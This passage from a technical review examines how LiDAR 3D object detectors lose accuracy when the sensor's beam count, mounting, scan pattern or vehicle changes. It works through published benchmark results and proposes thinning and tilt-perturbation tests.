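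The last column of the table shows that the number of points a network needs depends on the sensor. The network trained on 64-beam data needed 62 points per object to find half the objects with its own sensor, but 98 with the 32-beam sensor. Training on 32-beam data reduced this to 70. (The paper's text gives the reduction as 18 points, but its table gives 28.) Since the number of points on an object falls with the square of its distance, needing 70 points instead of 98 extends the distance at which the network finds half the objects by about 18%.

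These point counts come from one network design and cover all labelled objects together, so they are not thresholds for other detectors. Richter and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so differences of 6% or 7% could be partly due to chance. The mismatch effect as a whole is less likely to be due to chance, since it appeared on both sensors and in both measures.

### Thinning existing scans

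The thinning test, in which a tester deletes beams from labelled scans, has five steps:

1. Find out which beam recorded each point. nuScenes and ParisLuco3D store the beam number. KITTI does not, so the tester computes each point's elevation angle, arctan(z / √(x² + y²)), and sorts the angles into 64 groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. This has to happen before any shift in height, which would change the angles.
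2. Keep every second beam to imitate a 32-beam sensor, or every fourth for 16 beams. To make the horizontal step coarser too, sort the points of each remaining beam by rotation angle and keep every second one.
3. Leave the labels as they are, and run the source-trained detector on the full and the thinned validation scans without retraining.
4. Train the same design on thinned training scans as a reference.
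5. Group the objects by the number of points left in their boxes, for example 1–5, 6–20, 21–50, 51–100 and more than 100. Compute recall in each group at a fixed confidence threshold and draw one curve for each number of beams.

*LiDAR Distillation* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2022) recommends the clustering in step 1. The usual shortcut divides the field of view into 64 equal slices, which assigns some points to the wrong beam and leaves short, broken lines in the thinned scan. For step 2, *LiDAR Resolution Recovery via Foundation-Model-Guided Diffusion* (2026) describes thinning nuScenes by keeping beams at regular intervals in the stored numbering, always starting from the same beam during evaluation. A tester could repeat the test from each possible starting beam to see how much the score depends on that choice.

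If the curves for 64, 32 and 16 beams coincide, the detector loses objects only because they have fewer points. If the 16-beam curve is lower, the changed point pattern also hurts detection, and training on thinned scans may help. The comparison is imperfect because a car with 50 points at 16 beams is about half as far away as one with 50 points at 64 beams.

The team can also use the curve to forecast recall for a sensor it has not bought yet. Suppose the detector finds 95% of cars with more than 100 points, 70% of those with 20 to 100 and 20% of those with fewer. If the formula predicts that 30%, 40% and 30% of the site's cars will fall in these groups, the expected recall is 0.3 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% + 0.3 × 20%, or about 63%.

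The tester has to score the same objects at every beam count. Cui and colleagues removed all frames in which the target had fewer than 40 points, which left 3,770 frames for their 128-beam sensor but only 1,145 for the 16-beam one. CenterPoint found 99% of bicycles within 20 m with the 16-beam sensor, but the filter had left no bicycles beyond 20 m to test. The filter may also be one reason they found no reliable link between recall and the number of beams on the target, although each extra beam raised the average IoU of matched boxes by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

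#### Results on KITTI

Eskandar and colleagues thinned KITTI for nine detectors. The table gives the 3D AP of PV-RCNN.

| Beams in the test scans | Beams in the training scans | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 | 77.6 | 54.0 | 50.3 |
| 32 | 32 | 81.5 | 51.8 | 61.6 |
| 16 | 64 | 54.1 | 27.1 | 26.4 |
| 16 | 16 | 72.7 | 53.1 | 49.8 |

At 32 beams, training on the wrong density lowers the score by 4 points for cars and 11 for cyclists, but does not lower the pedestrian score. At 16 beams, it lowers the car score by 19 points and roughly halves the pedestrian and cyclist scores. The pedestrian reference score stays above 50 in both cases, so 16 beams still return enough LiDAR points to find KITTI's pedestrians, but the detector trained on 64 beams cannot use them.

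When the number of beams drops from 32 to 16, the scores of all nine detectors fall from 70–78 to 44–56 for cars, from 36–57 to 15–27 for pedestrians and from 26–62 to 9–26 for cyclists. A team that tests only cars would therefore underestimate the loss in detection of pedestrians and cyclists, who are more vulnerable.

In the Bosch test, the sparser sensor itself caused most of the loss, while at 16 beams in KITTI most of the loss comes from the mismatch with the training data. The KITTI test changes the beam pattern more. Herzog and Dietmayer describe a 32-beam Velodyne model, apparently the one in the Bosch test, whose beams near the horizon are only a third of a degree apart, as close as those of KITTI's 64-beam scanner in the same region. Deleting three of every four beams in KITTI leaves much wider gaps.

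Moving to a denser sensor is easier than moving to a sparser one. After training on 16-beam KITTI, all nine detectors scored higher on 64-beam scans than on 16-beam ones, and most came close to the reference trained on 64 beams. The Bosch network trained on 32 beams also did better with the 64-beam sensor than with the 32-beam one.

#### What thinning does not imitate

Thinning does not reproduce the new sensor's vertical field of view, and this difference alone can make the test too harsh or too lenient. Ding, Song and colleagues (2026) recorded one road junction with 16-, 64- and 128-beam sensors for *RESOLVE*. Their 64-beam sensor covers 45° vertically, so keeping every fourth beam would leave gaps of 2.9° between beams. The real 16-beam sensor covers 30° with gaps of 2°, so it puts about 40% more beams on a car than the thinned scan would.

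Thinning KITTI to 32 beams to match nuScenes would make the test too easy, because the remaining beams would be about 0.85° apart, compared with 1.33° in nuScenes. Teams should therefore match the angle between beams rather than the number of beams.

Adding beams also brings diminishing returns. In *RESOLVE*, a CenterPoint detector trained and tested on the same sensor had an mAP of 79.9 with 16 beams, 86.4 with 64 and 87.4 with 128. The sensors were mounted on signal poles and the scores were calculated with the lenient nuScenes matching rule, so the numbers would be different for a sensor on a vehicle, especially at an IoU threshold of 0.7.

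### An early test on a research vehicle

A closer imitation keeps only the source beams whose angles match those of the target sensor. Herzog and Dietmayer did this in 2019 for a research vehicle at Ulm University with a 32-beam Velodyne sensor. They ignored seven Velodyne beams that were irrelevant to road traffic and looked for KITTI beams with the same spacing as the other 25. Twelve selections fitted about equally well, and each training step used one of them at random. On KITTI scans thinned in the same way, random selection gave a bird's-eye-view AP of 57.7 for vehicles of moderate difficulty, compared with 55.7 for a fixed selection.

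No labelled scans were available from the research vehicle, so it was driven together with a second car. Both cars carried precise satellite positioning, which gave the second car's true position in every frame. The errors in the table are root-mean-square values.

| Distance | Frames | Second car found | Error in distance to its centre | Error in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 m | 663 | 97.0% | 0.41 m | 0.88 m |
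| 20–40 m | 1,053 | 80.9% | 0.58 m | 1.13 m |
| Over 40 m | 293 | 25.3% | 0.67 m | 1.22 m |

According to the formula, this sensor receives about 80 points from a car's rear at 40 m. Detection therefore collapsed at roughly the density at which the Bosch networks found half the objects. That may be a coincidence, because Herzog and Dietmayer suspect that KITTI's shortage of labelled distant cars also contributed. The test used one car, no reference detector and no count of false detections, so it cannot separate the effect of point density from that of the training data. A team without labels can still use it to find out, with little effort, at what distance its detector stops working.

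### Training at the target's density

If a detector fails the thinning test, the obvious remedy is to train it on thinned scans. Wei and colleagues developed this into a method called LiDAR Distillation, which they tested by adapting detectors from Waymo to nuScenes. Waymo's main sensor spreads 64 beams over 20° and the nuScenes sensor spreads 32 over 40°, so they keep 32 × 20/40 = 16 Waymo beams to match the average spacing of the nuScenes beams. Each Waymo beam also returns about twice as many points (2,258 compared with 1,084), so they keep every second point.

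Thinning scans discards information, so the method uses a network trained on full scans (the teacher) to guide a second network of the same design (the student). The student starts with the teacher's weights and trains on thinned copies of the same scans. Its training penalises wrong boxes and any difference between its bird's-eye-view features and the teacher's in regions that probably contain objects. The student thus learns to reproduce the teacher's full-scan features from fewer points.

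The gap between 64 and 16 beams is too large to distill well in one step, so the method first trains a 32-beam student, then uses it as the teacher for the 16-beam student. The method needs the target sensor's field of view and average points per beam but does not train on target scans.

The table gives bird's-eye-view AP and 3D AP for cars on nuScenes after training on Waymo. "Resized cars" is the method of Wang and colleagues.

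| Detector | Direct transfer | Resized cars | ST3D | LiDAR Distillation | LiDAR Distillation and ST3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND-IoU | 32.9 / 17.2 | 33.2 / 18.6 | 35.9 / 20.2 | 40.7 / 22.9 | 42.0 / 24.5 |
| PV-RCNN | 34.5 / 21.5 | 34.2 / 22.3 | 36.4 / 23.0 | 43.3 / 25.6 | 44.1 / 26.4 |
| PointPillars | 27.8 / 12.1 | 28.3 / 13.0 | 30.6 / 15.6 | 40.2 / 19.1 | 40.8 / 21.0 |

LiDAR Distillation gained 8 to 12 points in bird's-eye view and 4 to 7 in 3D. Resizing the cars gained at most 1.4 points in any of these tests. After fine-tuning on 5% of the nuScenes labels, the adapted detector also beat a detector trained from scratch on all of them.

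Experiments on thinned KITTI point clouds show how much of the gain comes from point density and how much from the teacher. The scores are PointPillars' 3D AP for cars at KITTI's moderate difficulty level.

| Test scans | Direct transfer | Trained on thinned scans | With the teacher as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 beams | 65.9 | 67.0 | 70.2 |
| 16 beams | 47.5 | 57.8 | 59.9 |
| 16 beams, half the points in each | 38.8 | 51.2 | 55.2 |

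When the difference in density is large, thinning the training data provides most of the gain and doesn't require building the teacher and student. The student loses accuracy on dense scans, and on Waymo itself the 3D AP of SECOND-IoU fell from 54.0 to 40.0. A fleet with both old and new sensors would need a separate detector for each, or one trained on a mixture of densities.

#### Adding points to the target scans

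The alternative is to fill in the sparse target scans and leave the detector unchanged. When Wei and colleagues tried this on 32-beam KITTI, simple interpolation lowered the 3D AP from 65.9 to 54.6, and a small neural network lowered it to 62.6. Accuracy fell because both methods added stray points that distorted the shapes of cars.

Newer generative models do better. *Physics-Aware Diffusion for LiDAR Point Cloud Densification* (2026) reports higher scores on nuScenes for the detectors CenterPoint and VoxelNeXt, without retraining either. However, densification takes 156 ms per scan on a fast graphics card, and the nuScenes sensor produces a scan every 50 ms, so for now the method suits offline work such as labelling better than driving.

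Merging successive scans also adds points, but it slows the detector down. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) describes merging nine nuScenes scans into one input. CenterPoint's mAP rose with the number of points, but when the evaluation accounted for the extra computing time, the delay outweighed the benefit of the added density. A team that compares densities by merging scans should therefore record processing time along with AP.

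### Size or density?

Wei and colleagues conclude from their Waymo-to-nuScenes results that point density is the key factor in the domain gap. Wang and colleagues had concluded two years earlier that it was car size. Both groups had good evidence, but they tested different pairs of datasets.

The pairs of datasets can be compared using the average car sizes that Zhang and colleagues list. In the table, the IoU is between the two datasets' average car boxes, placed with the same centre and heading. The point counts are the formula's results for the rear of a car at 30 m. The last column gives SECOND's 3D AP before and after Eskandar and colleagues tuned its anchor to the target dataset.

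| Transfer | IoU of average cars | Points in source → target | SECOND before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo to KITTI | 0.53 | 188 → 135 | 16.4 → 66.8 |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.61 | 22 → 135 | 5.0 → 41.6 |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 0.87 | 188 → 22 | 18.7 → 21.3 |
| KITTI to nuScenes | 0.61 | 135 → 22 | not tested |

When a detector trained on Waymo is tested on KITTI, the point density hardly changes but average-sized boxes fail the 0.7 threshold, so the size difference must matter more. When it is tested on nuScenes instead, average-sized boxes pass easily and cars have about a ninth as many points as in Waymo, so correcting the density helps more than correcting the size. When a detector trained on nuScenes is tested on KITTI, the density increases, which does little harm, and the size difference again matters more.

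Both problems occur when a detector trained on KITTI is tested on nuScenes. Wei and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the difference in car size is huge and that neither their method, LiDAR Distillation, nor ST3D works well alone. PointPillars had a 3D AP of 1.1 with direct transfer and 5.3 after they resized the training cars. Adding ST3D raised it to 6.6, and adding LiDAR Distillation to both raised it to 9.3. These results fit the earlier finding that using the true box sizes closed 80% of the gap for a KITTI-trained detector on Waymo but only 44% on nuScenes.

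Even for transfer from Waymo to nuScenes, where density is called a "key factor", it has not been shown to account for most of the gap. In experiments by Eskandar and colleagues, PV-RCNN scored 20.4 for cars with direct transfer and 37.9 when trained on nuScenes, a gap of 17.5 points. Deleting beams during training recovered 3.6 points, and tuning the anchor in a separate experiment recovered 2.2. Even if these gains added up, about two thirds of the gap would remain. Some of the remainder may still come from density, because thinned Waymo scans do not reproduce the beam angles of the nuScenes sensor, and some may come from differences in labels, streets and sensor mounting.

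For a new pair of datasets, the team can compute the first two numbers in the table before running any detector. If the average boxes have an IoU below 0.7, the team should correct for size first, because size errors can hide any benefit from matching the density. If the target has a quarter of the source's points or fewer, the thinning test is worth running for every class. If only half the points are missing, the KITTI results suggest a small loss for cars, but cyclists should still be tested separately.

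## Testing a changed mounting, sensor layout or vehicle

Even the same scanner model that recorded the training data can produce very different point clouds if the mounting, sensor layout or vehicle changes. The sensor's height and tilt determine which surfaces the beams reach, the vehicle's body blocks some beams, and a layout with several sensors combines points recorded from different positions.

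### How the mounting changes a scan

Mounting a scanner higher widens the bare area of road around the vehicle. If the lowest beam of a 32-beam scanner points 30° downwards, it reaches the road 3.0 m away at KITTI's mounting height of 1.73 m and 6.4 m away at ParisLuco3D's height of 3.70 m. The higher sensor also records more points on car roofs. If the near end of a 1.5 m high car is 10 m away, about three of the higher sensor's beams hit the roof, while the lower sensor's beams usually miss it. Shifting the scan so that the road lies at its height in the training data does not remove these extra roof points, which are rare in that data.

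Sensor tilt causes a height error that grows with distance. With one degree of pitch, a car 15 m ahead appears 26 cm too high or too low, which is about the most that an IoU threshold of 0.7 allows.

Blind spots depend on the shape of the vehicle. If a scanner sits 30 cm above the middle of the roof of a bus that is 3 m high and 2.5 m wide, the roof edge blocks every beam that drops more steeply than 0.3 m over 1.25 m. No beam reaches the road within 12.5 m of the side of the bus, and a pedestrian 1.7 m tall is completely hidden within 5.4 m. No detector can make up for the missing points, so buses usually carry sensors at the corners or ends.

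Merging the scans of several sensors fills the blind spots but breaks the usual link between distance from the origin and point density. If the coordinates start at the middle of the bus and one sensor sits 5 m further forward, a car 20 m ahead of the origin is 15 m from that sensor and returns 78% more points than the detector would normally receive for a car at 20 m. Merging also exposes calibration errors, since a half-degree heading error between two sensors places their points for the same car 44 cm apart at a distance of 50 m.

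### A taxi and a bus in Japan

Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025), in *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, measured how much such a change of layout degrades detection. They collected data with a taxi and a bus in Japanese cities and suburbs, and labelled it all under the same rules. The taxi had a 128-beam LiDAR on the roof and several 16-beam ones around the body. The bus had 40-beam and 64-beam LiDARs at the front, the rear and the front corners. For each vehicle, the detector received the merged points from all the sensors.

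They trained CenterPoint with pillars as its input and scored it on the bus's test scans, out to 120 m, with the nuScenes matching rule. Trained only on taxi data, it reached an mAP of 53.1, compared with 62.0 for the same design trained on bus data. The table shows the scores when they added bus data to the training.

| Training data | mAP | Car | Truck | Bus | Bicycle | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
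| Taxi only | 53.1 | 72.0 | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.9 | 65.0 |
| Taxi, then bus scans with pseudo-labels | 52.0 | 72.0 | 46.1 | 40.5 | 42.6 | 58.6 |
| Taxi, then 10% of the labelled bus scans | 61.8 | 73.7 | 46.7 | 70.9 | 53.2 | 64.5 |
| Taxi, then all labelled bus scans | 64.6 | 74.6 | 45.9 | 82.1 | 55.8 | 64.6 |
| Taxi and bus together | 64.5 | 75.0 | 45.5 | 86.6 | 51.2 | 63.9 |

Training with labels for a tenth of the bus data, at most 1,300 scans, closed nearly all of the gap to the bus-trained detector. Pseudo-labels from a larger offline detector did not narrow the gap overall. They slightly improved detection of buses but lowered scores by 6 points for pedestrians and 4 for bicycles. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that the offline detector could not label small objects accurately enough.

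Nearly four fifths of the gain from the first tenth of the labels comes from the bus class, where AP rises by 34.5 points. The taxi dataset probably contains too few buses, or too little variety among them, and this may matter more than the sensor layout. The taxi-trained detector also scored only 49.7 for buses on the taxi's own test scans, and adding the bus dataset to its training raised that to 66.4, although the taxi's sensors had not changed. For cars, direct transfer came within 3 points of training on both datasets, and for pedestrians it scored slightly higher.

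The 8.9-point gap in mAP is therefore a poor estimate of how much moving the sensors reduces accuracy. The two vehicles also carry different sensor models, and the datasets differ in size, with about 21,000 scans from the taxi and 13,000 from the bus. Because the bus dataset is smaller, the reference mAP of 62.0 is probably low. Using the 65.6 reached by the best detector in the study would widen the gap to 12.5 points. The nuScenes rule also ignores errors in box size and heading, so a test at an IoU of 0.7 could give a different result.

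Tanaka and colleagues reached 65.6 by training on both datasets and then fine-tuning only the network's middle layers on bus data. Fine-tuning only the detection head lowered the score from 64.5 to 63.2. This may be because the head mainly learns object sizes and labelling rules, which were the same for both vehicles. The differences are small, and chance could explain some of them.

### The nuScenes sensor on a tall van in Paris

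Sanchez and colleagues tested seven detectors on their Paris scans. They trained each detector separately on nuScenes, which used the same scanner model as the Paris scans, and on ONCE, both times without intensity. They scored the detectors by mAP, with an IoU threshold of 0.7 for four-wheeled vehicles, 0.5 for two-wheelers and 0.3 for pedestrians.

| Detector | nuScenes to nuScenes | nuScenes to Paris | ONCE to ONCE | ONCE to Paris |
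|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 18.4 | 10.6 | 28.6 | 8.3 |
| PointPillars | 35.3 | 10.9 | 45.5 | 12.4 |
| PV-RCNN | 29.6 | 17.3 | 52.4 | 10.6 |
| SECOND | 38.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 9.9 |
| CenterPoint | 35.0 | 13.4 | 59.5 | 8.5 |
| VoxelNeXt | 42.2 | 11.1 | 32.2 | 5.2 |
| DSVT | 44.2 | 9.1 | 64.4 | 16.9 |

The detectors trained on nuScenes kept only 21% to 58% of their score on the source dataset, even though nuScenes was recorded with the same scanner model as the test data. Those trained on ONCE, which was recorded with a 40-beam sensor, kept 14% to 29%. The matching sensor may have helped, but the comparison is rough because the two groups were scored on different sets of classes.

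The sensor's height is only one possible cause of the loss. The Paris scanner also turned at half the speed of the nuScenes scanner, and the streets were far more crowded, with 56 labelled pedestrians per scan compared with 6 in nuScenes. Sanchez and colleagues do not mention correcting for the height, and without a correction the usual crop limits would remove most of each car. A tester can conclude that using the benchmark's scanner does not guarantee good transfer, but cannot tell how much of the loss came from the mounting without a detector trained in Paris for comparison.

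Adding intensity as an input on the transfer from nuScenes to Paris lowered CenterPoint's score from 13.4 to 10.5 and DSVT's from 9.1 to 3.5, and it also hurt PointPillars. Networks that assign a class to each point did better with intensity on the same transfer, so intensity did carry useful information. The detectors had probably learned to use it in a way that was too specific to nuScenes.

### From a car to a drone, a legged robot and a sidewalk robot

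Using the same type of sensor on different machines better isolates the effect of the mounting. *Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection* (Liang et al., 2025) presents Pi3DET, a dataset of 51,545 labelled scans from a car, a drone and a four-legged robot. Each carried a 64-beam LiDAR covering 22.5° above and below the horizontal. The car's roll and pitch stayed below 5°, while those of the other two machines reached 20°. The legged robot's sensor scans most objects from below, and the drone's scans them from above.

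They tried two ways of making the viewpoints more alike. The first tilts the car's scans at random during training. The second, called a virtual platform pose, uses the robot's measured position and tilt to convert each robot scan to the coordinates of a level sensor at the car's height. The table gives vehicle AP at an IoU of 0.7 for Voxel R-CNN trained on the car's scans.

| Method | Legged robot, from above / 3D | Drone, from above / 3D |
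|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | 44.0 / 31.2 | 52.9 / 38.0 |
| Random tilt in training | 45.4 / 33.0 | 60.2 / 39.9 |
| Viewpoint aligned | 44.4 / 32.2 | 59.8 / 39.3 |
| Both | 48.5 / 36.1 | 64.5 / 41.5 |
| In-domain reference | 54.9 / 39.7 | 68.5 / 46.5 |

Aligning the viewpoint alone closed 12% of the 3D gap for the legged robot and 15% for the drone. Combining it with random tilt closed 57% and 41%, respectively. Some of this gain may come from training on pseudo-labels, which happens in the same stage as the alignment. The modest effect of alignment alone is plausible because converting coordinates cannot add the surfaces that a car's sensor would have seen from its own height.

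The 3D gap for the legged robot is 11.0 points at an IoU threshold of 0.5, compared with 8.5 at 0.7. In the transfer from Waymo to KITTI, where the detector predicted boxes of the wrong size, the gap nearly vanished at low thresholds. The robot's gap is larger at the lower threshold, so its detector must be missing vehicles, placing boxes badly or adding false detections.

A detector can lose more accuracy moving between two cars than moving from a car to a robot. PV-RCNN trained on nuScenes scored 30.2 in 3D on Pi3DET's car scans, 32.6 points below its reference. When trained on Pi3DET's car scans, it scored 13.4 points below the reference on the legged robot and 9.5 points below on the drone. However, the robots' references are probably low. The legged robot's scans contain about 6,000 labelled vehicles, compared with about 132,000 in the car's, and the full adaptation method outscored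 the reference on the legged robot. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) offers shared data and test rules for transfer between such machines.

The amount of random tilt affects detection accuracy. For the legged robot, PV-RCNN's 3D AP rose from 26.8 without tilt to 30.0 with tilts of up to 5°, then fell to 21.4 with tilts of up to 8°. For the drone, 3° was the best of the three settings. Liang and colleagues explain that large angles push points outside the detection range. Their crop runs from 2 m below the road to 4 m above it, so at 8° the road falls outside the crop beyond 14 m on the side that tilts down and beyond 28 m on the side that tilts up.

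#### A delivery robot among pedestrians

*UADA3D* (Wozniak, Hansson et al., 2024) studied a delivery robot with a 16-beam LiDAR that drives on sidewalks in Europe. Its sensor is mounted much lower than a car's, and the objects around it are closer. All are within 15 m, and most pedestrians and cyclists are within 10 m, while objects in driving datasets are typically 20 to 30 m away. Being close does not always help, because a sensor with a 30° vertical field of view covers only 1.1 m of a person standing 2 m away and so misses the head, the feet or both.

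*UADA3D* reports direct transfer to the robot from several sources, with the road at zero height in every case. The scores are for CenterPoint, averaged over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

| Source | Beams | mAP from above | mAP in 3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 64 | 33.8 | 24.4 |
| nuScenes | 32 | 33.4 | 7.5 |
| Simulated driving data | 64 | 26.0 | 5.4 |
| Simulated driving data | 16 | 34.0 | 15.1 |
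| Robot (in-domain reference) | 16 | 59.5 | 48.4 |

The detector trained on simulated 16-beam data scores 33 points below the reference in 3D, even though the simulated sensor has as many beams as the robot's. An unknown part of this gap comes from the change from simulation to reality. The detectors trained on KITTI and nuScenes score almost the same in bird's-eye view but differ by 17 points in 3D, so the nuScenes-trained detector's boxes probably have the wrong height or vertical position, even after the alignment.

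Wozniak and colleagues adapt the detector with unlabelled robot scans. They train a second network to predict from an object's features which dataset it came from, and train the detector to produce features that make this prediction fail. Adapting from KITTI to the robot raised the 3D score from 24.4 to 40.1. The paper reports that this closed 37% of the gap, but its scores give 65%. Two of the four rival methods, both developed on driving datasets, did worse than no adaptation.

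### Changing the scan pattern

Sensors also differ in the order and directions in which they fire. A solid-state LiDAR covers a fan-shaped area in front of the vehicle instead of a full circle, and many sweep it in a zigzag. *CMD* (Deng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset built to test the effect of these differences. Two spinning LiDARs, with 128 and 32 beams, and a solid-state LiDAR were stacked on one car and synchronised to within a millisecond, and each recorded 10,000 scans. The streets, objects and labels are therefore the same for all three.

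Based on the published resolutions, the rear of a car at 30 m should return about 8 rows of 9 points from the 128-beam sensor, 3 rows of 18 from the 32-beam sensor and 14 rows of 17 from the solid-state sensor. The two spinning sensors put similar numbers of points on the car (72 and 54), but in very different patterns.

The table shows the mAP of Voxel R-CNN over cars, trucks, pedestrians and cyclists. Each column corresponds to one training sensor, and the diagonal gives the in-domain reference scores. The IoU thresholds are lenient, at 0.5 for cars and trucks and 0.25 for pedestrians and cyclists.

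| Tested on | Trained on 128 beams | Trained on 32 beams | Trained on solid-state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 beams | 26.4 | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| 32 beams | 11.8 | 26.6 | 14.1 |
| Solid-state | 14.4 | 13.3 | 30.1 |

Every change of sensor lowered the score by 12 to 20 points, roughly half to three quarters of the reference score. Switching between spinning and solid-state sensors lowered it by 16 points on average, compared with 17 for switching between the two spinning sensors, so the scan pattern itself can't explain most of the loss.

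Much of the gap in scores between sensors comes from intensity. The 128-beam sensor reports intensities from 0 to 512 and the others from 0 to 256, and the two worst results are both on the 128-beam sensor. Deng and colleagues used logarithms and a standard transform for skewed data to make the intensity distributions match. This alone raised the score of a detector trained on the solid-state sensor and tested on the 128-beam sensor from 6.9 to 17.1, closing more than half of the gap. The remaining gap of about 9 points includes the effects of scan pattern, point density and any other differences. For a detector trained on 128 beams and tested on 32, the same correction raised the score from 11.8 to 16.5, and also thinning the training scans raised it to 19.0.

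A team that switches to a solid-state sensor should therefore compare intensity histograms before concluding that the zigzag scan pattern is the problem. It should also check that the detector's range matches the area the new sensor covers. In *CL3D*, Peng, Zhu and Ma (2022) adapted a detector from nuScenes to a solid-state sensor. They used the nuScenes data out to 50 m in every direction, but the solid-state sensor covers 60° ahead out to 100 m, so a detector set up for the nuScenes area ignores everything in the farther 50 m. They moved the solid-state scans and boxes back by 50 m so that both datasets filled the same range of coordinates, and report a considerable improvement.

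Some newer sensors never repeat their scan pattern. *Cyclops* (2026), a method for turning LiDAR scans into colour images, relies on this property. While such a sensor stands still, successive scans fill the gaps between earlier points, whereas a spinning sensor keeps tracing nearly the same lines. When a vehicle with a non-repeating sensor stops at a red light, a detector that merges several scans may therefore cover the scene much more completely than it could with a single scan. It is worth scoring recordings made at a standstill separately from those made on the move.

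### Perturbing the height and tilt

Before anyone drills a hole in a roof, a team can estimate how much mounting error its detector tolerates. The test proposed here needs only labelled source scans. It uses the same rotation that Liang and colleagues apply in training, but on validation scans and one angle at a time. With x pointing forward, z pointing up and the origin at the sensor, a pitch of α moves each point to

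x′ = x cos α + z sin α, z′ = −x sin α + z cos α.

A positive α lowers everything ahead, as if the sensor were tilted upwards. Roll works the same way with y in place of x.

1. Shift all points and box centres vertically, in steps of 10 cm up to 1 m in both directions. In a separate run, rotate them in steps of 0.5° up to 5°.
2. Crop each altered scan with the usual limits and run the detector without retraining it.
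3. Score the detections against the moved boxes, keeping the size and heading of each box unchanged. Do this for each class and for near and distant objects separately, because tilt affects distant objects more.
4. Plot AP against the offset. The tolerance is the largest offset at which AP stays within a limit set beforehand, such as 2 points below the unaltered score.
5. Compare the tolerance with the errors expected on the new vehicle, including those from load, braking and calibration.

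The labels become less accurate at large angles because the boxes stay upright while the cars tilt. For a 4.5 m car, the error at each end is 8 cm at 2° and 20 cm at 5°, so some of the drop in the detector's score beyond a few degrees comes from label error.

Suppose the curves show a tolerance of 15 cm in height and 1° in pitch, and the team plans to move the scanner from 1.73 m to 2.50 m. The 77 cm difference is far outside the tolerance, so the software has to shift every scan to compensate. The error that remains after the shift must be within the tolerance. If the suspension sinks by 5 cm under load, the height is still within it, but if the van pitches by 1.5° under braking, the tilt exceeds it and the detector may fail while the vehicle is stopping for something. The team can correct each scan with the pitch from a motion sensor, or train the detector with random tilt. Training with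 random tilt lowers accuracy only slightly on a level vehicle. In Liang and colleagues' tests, it lowered the 3D AP of PV-RCNN++ from 57.0 to 56.6 on the car and raised it from 22.4 to 31.1 on the legged robot.

The test only moves existing points, so it cannot show what a sensor would record from a new position. The team can easily add blind spots by working out from a drawing which directions the new vehicle's body will block and deleting the points in those directions from the source scans. It then counts the labelled objects that disappear. For a lower sensor, it can also delete the points on car roofs and other surfaces that would be hidden. A higher sensor would record surfaces that are missing from the source scans, so the team needs real scans from that height. A few dozen labelled scans from different streets, taken with a scanner on a temporary mast, would be enough to reveal a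 large loss in detection performance.

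## Detector and training choices that affect transfer

Before a team has any scans from the new site, it can choose the detector's architecture, alter the training scans, change the network's input and add source datasets. Published tests cover all four options. Most of the changes that improve detection on some transfers have little effect on others or make it worse.

### Nine detectors on six transfers

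Eskandar and colleagues trained nine detectors and tested each on six transfers without training on target data. Many of the detectors differ from another in only one component, which helps to isolate that component's effect. The table gives their 3D AP for cars, with the highest score in each column in bold. VOTR is a transformer, so each voxel can draw on distant voxels as well as its immediate neighbours.

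| Detector | KITTI to 32 beams | KITTI to 16 beams | Waymo to KITTI | Waymo to nuScenes | Waymo to Kirkland | nuScenes to KITTI | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 74.7 | 51.7 | 5.0 | 12.0 | 19.2 | 13.8 | 29.4 |
| PointPillars | 70.5 | 53.2 | 12.8 | 20.9 | 46.8 | 0.0 | 34.0 |
| SECOND | 73.5 | 50.7 | 9.9 | 17.8 | 46.0 | 6.4 | 34.1 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 77.0 | **56.1** | 20.1 | 19.7 | 52.2 | 7.5 | 38.8 |
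| Voxel R-CNN with VOTR | 76.1 | 55.7 | **21.3** | 15.3 | 49.2 | 19.3 | 39.5 |
| CenterPoint | 71.2 | 52.8 | 13.8 | 19.1 | 50.2 | 9.0 | 36.0 |
| PV-RCNN, anchor-free | 71.4 | 44.2 | 15.1 | 20.6 | 52.8 | **28.5** | 38.8 |
| PV-RCNN | **77.6** | 54.1 | 16.6 | 20.4 | **54.3** | 10.5 | 38.9 |
| VOTR-TSD | 76.3 | 55.6 | 15.8 | **21.3** | 52.5 | 26.3 | **41.3** |

Five detectors rank first in at least one of the six columns. The anchor-free PV-RCNN ranks last on 16-beam KITTI but first when trained on nuScenes and tested on KITTI. PointPillars ranks second when trained on Waymo and tested on nuScenes but scores zero on nuScenes-to-KITTI transfer.

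Eskandar and colleagues conclude that transformers transfer better than convolutional networks when the detector also uses features from individual points, as VOTR-TSD does. The evidence for this is thin. VOTR-TSD owes its lead in the mean to the transfer from nuScenes to KITTI, and without that column Voxel R-CNN leads with 45.0, ahead of PV-RCNN with 44.6 and VOTR-TSD with 44.3. Voxel R-CNN also has the highest mean for pedestrians. Without point features, the transformer can do real damage. Adding it to Voxel R-CNN lowered the Waymo-to-KITTI scores from 55.3 to 30.0 for pedestrians and from 34.8 to 1.6 for cyclists. (The paper's mean scores for cyclists do not match its individual results, so they are best ignored.)

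Some scores are too low to rank the detectors. From Waymo to nuScenes, no detector scores above 7.0 for pedestrians or 3.5 for cyclists. Even a PV-RCNN trained on nuScenes scores 1.7 for cyclists on nuScenes, so the Waymo-to-nuScenes cyclist scores don't measure transfer. From nuScenes to KITTI, seven of the nine detectors score below 0.1 for cyclists.

For cars, the best of the nine architectures reaches only 21.3 when trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI. A team choosing between modern detectors should therefore give more weight to how each one is trained than to its architecture, and test two or three candidates on thinned source scans if it expects the new sensor to produce sparser scans.

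### Altering the training scans

Random object scaling enlarges or shrinks objects and their boxes together in the training scans, so the network trains on a wider range of sizes. Eskandar and colleagues applied it to detectors trained only on Waymo's cars. The table gives 3D AP.

| Detector | Waymo (source) | Waymo to KITTI | Waymo to nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 57.4 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
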